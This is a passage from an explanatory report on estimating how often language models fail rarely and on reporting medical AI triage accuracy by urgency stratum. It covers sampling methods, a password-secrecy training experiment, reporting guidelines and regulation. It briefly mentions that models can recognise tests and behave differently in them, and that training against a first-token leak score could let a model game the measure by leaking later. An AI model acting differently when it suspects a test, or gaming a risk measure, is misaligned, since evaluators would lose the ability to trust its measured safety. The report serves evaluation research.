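The estimate is right on average as long as the substitute can produce every bad answer that the real system can, but a single estimate can still be far off. A third bad answer might have a probability of 0.0005 in the real system but only 0.0001 in the substitute. It would be missing from 95% of samples of 500 answers. Those samples would give an estimate of about 0.0001 when the truth is 0.0006, with no sign that anything was wrong. When the answer did turn up, its weight of 5 would push the estimate to about 0.01, about 17 times the true value.

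Angell and colleagues used modified versions of each model as the substitute and chose the version whose failures best matched the original's. Their estimates from 1,000 weighted answers per request generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones. They also estimated how often two models flattered users or made up facts in response to leading but harmless questions, using only 5% as many answers as ordinary sampling needed. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, with the largest reduction for the rarest behaviours. It could estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000 from about 500 answers.

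Their evidence is weaker for rarer failures. When 1 in 10,000 answers is bad, a reference sample of 10,000 contains one bad answer on average and none 37% of the time. The researchers left out requests whose reference sample had no bad answers, since an estimate can't be divided by zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero. The score also lets the evaluator penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

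Angell and colleagues' method requires the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so outsiders can't use it on a closed product such as ChatGPT Health. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model, not a substitute, and regularly shifts effort towards the partly written answers that seem most likely to end in the rare event. It was more efficient and more reliable than ordinary sampling in the paper's experiments, but it too requires access to the model's internals, which it uses to guide the sampling.

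### Reaching a rare event in stages

An evaluator who can only send messages and read replies can split a small probability into several larger ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) does this with subset simulation, a technique from structural engineering. The paper estimates how often a random prompt would make a model write at least 20,000 tokens (pieces of words). Replies that long waste computing time and money.

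For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, they began with 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the answers had at least 878 tokens. Small random changes to those prompts produced new ones, and the researchers kept only the changes that still led to answers of at least 878 tokens. The longest tenth of this second group had at least 1,719 tokens, and the longest tenth of a third group had at least 8,118. In the fourth group, 33.5% reached 20,000. The estimate is the product of the four shares:

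0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335, or about 1 in 3,000

This took 3,700 evaluations. The same number of random prompts would have contained about one such answer, too few for a useful estimate.

The saving is smaller for less rare events. In 16 of the 40 tests on open models, the behaviour was so common that ordinary sampling was enough, and these tests used 200 evaluations, the paper's lowest count. For one Nvidia model, it took 2,800 evaluations to estimate that 0.93% of prompts led to answers reaching 20,000 tokens. Ordinary sampling would have found about 26 such answers in 2,800 evaluations, enough for a fair estimate.

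Eshra and colleagues compared their method with ordinary sampling in four cases. In each case, the average of five runs of their method fell within the 95% interval from ordinary sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in those comparisons.

Subset simulation needs a measure that rises gradually as a case approaches failure. Answer length works well because a prompt that produces 8,000 tokens is often close to one that produces 20,000. If a single phrase turns an otherwise normal answer into a dangerous one, the earlier stages can't guide the search toward that failure, and the search may settle on a different, more common kind.

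The rates also apply only to the artificial prompts in the study. A small language model determined which prompts were likely, and replacing it with another changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. The researchers say the figures are a common yardstick for comparing models and don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use.

### Training a model so that its risk is easier to forecast

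Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model when its worst failures are hard to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small group that represents the test set and a large group that represents deployment. They use Jones and colleagues' method to forecast the highest risks in the large group from the small one, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error.

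In the main language experiment, the model had to keep a password secret. The riskiest kind of prompt made up 0.32% of the inputs, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The proposed training method cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Training only to lower the risk cut it by a factor of less than 6. In a simple navigation game where an agent must avoid traps, the proposed method cut the squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training for a better score.

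A model can also become more predictable by becoming worse. In one version without safeguards, the forecast error fell sharply while the highest chance of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version therefore uses only the adjustments that would lower an input's risk. That version made the password model far safer as well as easier to forecast, so its results don't isolate the benefit of predictability. Another version, meant to change the model as little as possible, cut the squared error by a factor of 4.4 on passwords and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat messages, which roughly halves the typical error.

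Training against a risk measure can also make the measure unreliable. The password score looked only at the first token of a reply, so a model could have learned to reveal the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a trained model and found no leaks, while the untrained model had leaked in 388. By the rule of three, a leak rate of up to about 1 in 2,700 would still be possible, even if the replies were independent. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, much smaller than today's leading models, and the method needs a deployment-sized set of training inputs. The method makes most sense for a developer who expects to make many forecasts from small tests.

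### When deployment differs from the test

Suppose a system always fails on one kind of message, which makes up 1 in 100,000 of the test traffic. A test of 30,000 messages has a 74% chance of containing none, in which case the evaluator would conclude that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. If that kind of message grows to 1 in 1,000 after launch, the real rate will be ten times that bound, which was correct only for the mix of messages in the test traffic.

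Each method depends on the test in its own way:

| Method | What it assumes | What breaks it in use |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | Independent cases, drawn as they occur in use | A kind of case that fails becomes more common |
| Repeated sampling | The tested inputs and wordings are the ones that matter | People phrase the same request differently |
| Extrapolation | A straight tail, and a test that includes the riskiest kinds of input | A new kind of input carries far more risk than the line predicts |
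| Importance sampling | A substitute that produces all the important failures | Different inputs lead to failures that the substitute rarely produces |
| Subset simulation | Known prompt probabilities and a gradual measure of severity | Real prompts have different probabilities |
| Training for forecasts | Training inputs that resemble those in deployment | Users bring kinds of input that were absent from training |

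Extrapolation is especially vulnerable to differences between test and deployment inputs. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of inputs can look almost identical by standard measures and still differ enormously in their highest risks once the deployment is large enough. When they tested the password model only on the mildest kind of prompt and deployed it on the others, the squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. Training under the same mismatch reduced the error by a factor of almost 60, but it required samples of the deployment prompts, which a developer won't have for an attack that nobody has invented yet.

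The model may also behave differently in use, because many models can recognise a test. To address both problems, OpenAI runs a new model on conversations that closely resemble real use and counts how often it misbehaves, as described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). The resulting rates were informative about behaviour after release, and the model showed signs of suspecting a test about as often in the simulation as in real use. Outside researchers can start from public chat collections instead of private logs, with some success.

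Eshra and colleagues point out that such a simulation counts failures directly, so it can't estimate how often very rare ones occur. Angell and colleagues suggest modelling the prompts that ordinary users send and applying importance sampling to them, which would combine realistic inputs with estimates of rare outputs.

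## What should a report by stratum contain, and who requires one?

The main results of a test by stratum can fit in two tables. One gives accuracy, errors and harm for each kind of case, and the other gives the effect of changing one feature of a case. The EU's AI Act and reporting guidelines for medical research call for parts of this information, but most published evaluations of medical AI don't even report results by sex or age.

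### A specimen table

The figures below are for an imaginary triage assistant that uses the same four levels as the ChatGPT Health test. Each case describes a different patient and was sent to the assistant once.

| Stratum | Share of real messages | Independent cases | Accuracy (95% interval) | Under-triage | Over-triage | Harm per 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 40% | 200 | 82% (76–87%) | – | 18% | 72 |
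| B: doctor within weeks | 35% | 200 | 88% (83–92%) | 4% | 8% | 56 |
| C: doctor within 24–48 hours | 23% | 200 | 85% (79–89%) | 5% | 10% | 138 |
| D: obvious emergencies | 1% | 300 | 96% (93–98%) | 4% | – | 40 |
| D: less obvious emergencies | 1% | 300 | 70% (65–75%) | 30% | – | 300 |
| All, at real shares | 100% | 1,200 | 85% (82–88%) | 2.9% | 12.3% | 606 |

Each stratum's share comes from actual use, because emergencies make up half of the test cases but only 2% of real messages. Readers can use these shares to reweight the results.

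The third column counts patients, not answers, so the count would still be 300 if the evaluator had sent each emergency 16 times. A figure that covers only some of the cases in a row needs its own count. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, the row for patients with a collapsed lung lists 1,696 X-rays, but the model's sensitivity to enlarged hearts in that row is 39% plus or minus 25 points. The margin is wide because few of those patients had an enlarged heart.

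The same study illustrates why a report needs separate columns for missed cases and false alarms. The model caught 60% of enlarged hearts in Black patients and 43% in white patients, but it also raised more false alarms for Black patients. Accuracy alone, at 83% for Black patients and 87% for white patients, would suggest only that the model served Black patients worse.

Evaluators should also publish the raw counts so that readers can check the percentages. For patients with fluid in the lungs, the study lists an accuracy of 80%, a sensitivity of 47% and a specificity of 10%. Accuracy always lies between sensitivity and specificity, so at least one of these figures is wrong, probably the 10%.

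The evaluator has to state the weights used to calculate the harm column. Here an over-triage counts as 1 unit of harm, and an under-triage counts as 2 at level B, 10 at level C and 100 at level D. Less obvious emergencies account for 1% of messages and 2% of errors, but half of the harm. Readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own to the two error columns.

Under the table, the evaluator should add a note stating which strata were chosen in advance. It might read, "We fixed the four levels and the division of emergencies on 1 March, before collecting any answers. Two physicians who had not seen the system's answers decided which emergencies were less obvious. We compared adults with children only after seeing the results, so that comparison is exploratory." The note should also give the model's version and the test dates.

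The second table covers changes by condition. The evaluator sent the 300 less obvious emergencies again with one feature added each time.

| Feature added | Share of such messages in real use | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right | Change in accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A relative plays down the symptoms | 4% | 24 | 6 | −6.0 points (−9.5 to −2.5) |
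| The patient has no insurance | 6% | 14 | 8 | −2.0 points (−5.1 to +1.1) |
| Spelling mistakes | 25% | 15 | 12 | −1.0 point (−4.4 to +2.4) |

Only the relative's remark has a clear effect, with a p-value of about 0.001, or 0.004 after correction for three comparisons. Because the remark is rare, it lowers accuracy on these emergencies in real use by only about a quarter of a point, but accuracy is still six points lower for patients whose relatives make such remarks.

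### From a test to a dashboard

A test comes with reference answers, but in a live service they come later, and many never arrive. Hospitals examine the people whom the assistant sends to the emergency department, but if it wrongly tells someone to see a doctor in two days, the company may never learn what happened.

A dashboard that uses only known outcomes will therefore make the assistant look better than it is. At the rates in the specimen table, 100,000 messages contain 2,000 emergencies, of which the assistant catches 1,660 and misses 340. If hospitals confirm all the catches but only one miss in ten becomes known, the dashboard will show a sensitivity of 98% when the true figure is 83%.

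To correct this, physicians can audit a sample of the roughly 96,000 messages that the assistant did not send to the emergency department. A random sample of 1,000 would contain only three or four missed emergencies. A simple filter can help them find more, as it can when building a test set. Suppose the filter flags 4,000 messages, and the physicians review 600 of those and 400 of the other 92,000. If they find 45 missed emergencies among the 600, each represents about 6.7 messages (4,000/600), so the flagged group contains about 300 missed emergencies.

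If reviewers find no missed emergencies among the other 400 messages, the unflagged group could still contain up to about 700, by the rule of three. Reviewing more unflagged messages would lower this limit, although reviewers would find fewer errors per message. The company also has to record each message's chance of selection to weight the results correctly.

Alerts need a separate threshold for each stratum, because the same drop can be noise in one and a serious fault in another. Suppose the audit provides the equivalent of 50 independent cases a month of less obvious emergencies, on which the assistant is normally 70% accurate. An alert at 60% or below would go off by chance about one month in twelve, but would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 55% within a month. The same ten-point threshold would be far too large for 1,000 routine messages at 85% accuracy, where chance rarely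 moves the result by more than about three points. A company can accept more false alerts for emergencies, because discovering a fault late does more harm there.

An alert should also go off when the share of cases in any stratum changes. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, warn that a device's performance can drift because its patients change or because a hospital replaces or updates its equipment. Reporting performance by patient group and by equipment helps to tell these causes apart.

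### What guidelines and laws require

The demand for such breakdowns in AI is fairly recent. In 2019 Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that accompany a model and report its performance separately for different groups and conditions. In 2023 Burnell and colleagues argued in *Science* that researchers should publish the result for every test case as well as breakdowns, so that others can form their own strata. For example, the triage study's supplementary tables were detailed enough for readers to trace most of the missed emergencies to one asthma patient.

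Three guidelines now cover much of medical AI research. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items for studies of models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) adapts those items to language models. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) covers diagnostic tests. Journals often ask researchers to follow such guidelines, but the guidelines are not law.

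| Guideline | Results by group | Precision | What was planned in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI, April 2024 | For key subgroups | Confidence intervals | Protocol and registration, or a statement that there were none |
| TRIPOD-LLM, January 2025 | Not in the item on performance | Not in the item on performance | Metrics; protocol only for studies in healthcare settings |
| STARD-AI, September 2025 | If the researchers analysed them | Such as confidence intervals | Planned analyses kept apart from exploratory ones |

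TRIPOD+AI comes closest to the specimen table. The *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024) recommends that researchers justify their sample size and report the number of outcome events in each analysis. It also recommends decision curves, which let readers weigh each kind of error by how harmful they consider it. But its examples of subgroups are traits such as sex and ethnicity, not severity of illness.

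The TRIPOD-LLM checklist is weaker on this point, although it is the one written for systems like ChatGPT Health. Its performance item requires only results on metrics chosen in advance or from human evaluation, so a study could satisfy it with a single average. Other items are useful for the notes under a table, including the model's version, the dates when the researchers used a closed model, and the qualifications of the people who judged its answers. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* checked 23 studies of kidney care against the checklist and found that few addressed fairness or bias.

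Under STARD-AI, researchers should tabulate the test's results against the correct diagnoses, which shows both false positives and false negatives. They should also give the range of severity among patients with the disease and say whether the data match the mix of cases expected in use. They need to report an analysis of errors or bias only "if undertaken". In one study's completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, the entries for bias assessment and the choice of sample size are blank.

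The EU's AI Act is binding and requires providers of high-risk systems, including emergency patient triage systems, to declare accuracy in the instructions for use. "When appropriate", the instructions must also cover performance for specific persons or groups the system is meant to be used on. That wording clearly covers a breakdown by age or sex, but a provider could argue that it doesn't cover a breakdown into obvious and less obvious emergencies, because those are kinds of case rather than groups of people. The rules for such triage systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

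In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance in January 2025 recommending that makers of AI devices report performance for relevant subgroups, with confidence intervals. FDA guidance isn't legally binding. About 97% of the AI devices covered in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reached the market through a route that relies on a new device's similarity to an existing one and doesn't require independent clinical evidence for the new one. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither FDA approval nor the European CE mark shows that a product is safe for specific groups of patients.

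### How often developers report results by group

For *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*, Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024) read the public summaries of 692 devices. They found that 81.6% of the summaries did not give the ages of the people studied and that 3.6%, or 25 devices, gave race or ethnicity. These figures describe who took part or who the device was for, not how many developers reported performance by age or race, which is rarer still. The finding is often repeated as fewer than 19% of devices reporting on age subgroups and fewer than 4% giving race or ethnicity, which is roughly how *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* states it.

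| Review | What it counted | Sex | Age | Race or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muralidharan and colleagues | Devices with details of the people studied or intended users | – | 18.4% | 3.6% |
| Windecker and colleagues | Devices with a clinical study and any information on the subgroup | 28.7% | 23.2% | – |
| Lin and colleagues | Devices with performance by subgroup | 7.1% | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| Walston and colleagues | Published studies with both the size of each subgroup and its results | 13.0% | 7.3% | 1.5% |

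The evidence is mixed on whether reporting is improving. Lin and colleagues found performance reported by subgroup for 2.5% of devices cleared before 2021 and 19.3% of those cleared from 2021 on. The FDA issued recommendations on monitoring bias in 2021. Walston and colleagues found no clear rise over time in 545 published studies of commercial radiology products. Both findings can be right because the first review covers summaries submitted to a regulator and the second covers journal articles. Manufacturer-funded studies were about as likely as others to include results by subgroup.

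None of the four reviews gives a figure for results by urgency or severity, so they can't show how often developers report the most dangerous cases separately. Their coverage also ends in 2023 or 2024. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* lists almost twice as many devices as Lin and colleagues examined.

Walston and colleagues calculated how low a subgroup's results could be, given a published average. Studies of one chest X-ray product, Lunit Insight CXR, found an average sensitivity of 84%, and about 47% of the patients were women. Sensitivity for women could therefore be as low as 66%. For a group that makes up 14% of patients, such as Asian patients in a typical dataset, it could be zero. These subgroup figures are calculated lower limits rather than measured results. Of the product's 34 studies, 16 did report results for some subgroup.

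AI laboratories publish their own test results in system cards for new models. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 broke down safety results by type of prohibited content. For health, it gave average scores on HealthBench and error rates for a few specific problems, including mistakes in potentially urgent situations. These error rates bring the card closer to a report by stratum than an average alone would, but the rate for urgent situations doesn't show how many mild complaints the model treats as urgent.

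### Objections to reporting by stratum

The most practical objection is that collecting details about patients takes time and staff, and measuring accuracy in small groups requires a larger study. Walston and colleagues calculated that measuring a tuberculosis detector's sensitivity by sex to within five percentage points takes about 139 infected patients of each sex. If 10% of patients have tuberculosis, the study needs about 2,800 patients in all, more than twice as many as one study they examined had. They estimated that 14 of 21 tuberculosis datasets may be too small for a comparison by sex.

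Cost is a good reason to limit the number of strata, but a weaker reason to publish only an average. A triage test's reference answers already include the urgency of every case, so breaking down the results by urgency costs nothing extra. The main expense is finding enough emergency cases.

Privacy is harder to protect when the cases come from real patients. If a table lists three patients over 90 with a rare disease and one missed diagnosis, people at the hospital may recognize them. An evaluator can omit small rows, but readers may be able to recover a missing row by subtracting the others from the total, so the evaluator often has to omit a second row too. The omitted groups may be the ones the system handles worst. An independent auditor could examine the results for those groups in confidence and publish only whether they meet a standard. Invented vignettes avoid the privacy problem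 but are less realistic.

Once strata are public, developers may also tune their systems to them. A company could train its assistant on many asthma attacks and raise its published score without improving how it handles other disguised emergencies. To make this harder, evaluators can publish the definition of each stratum but keep the test cases secret and replace them regularly. They can also search for weaknesses that no published stratum covers. Crude tuning, such as sending everyone who mentions breathing to the emergency department, would increase over-triage at the lower urgency levels. Publishing only an average would not solve the problem, because developers would then have a reason to tune to the average.

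Some people object that these products aren't meant for extreme cases, as critics of the triage study did. The objection has some force, since a product that almost never receives emergencies should mostly be judged on other things. The specimen table already accounts for this by including each stratum's share of cases and the harm assigned to each error. If a missed emergency counted as 10 units of harm instead of 100, less obvious emergencies would account for 10% of the total harm instead of half. A company that believes its users rarely bring emergencies can support that claim by publishing the share of cases that are emergencies.
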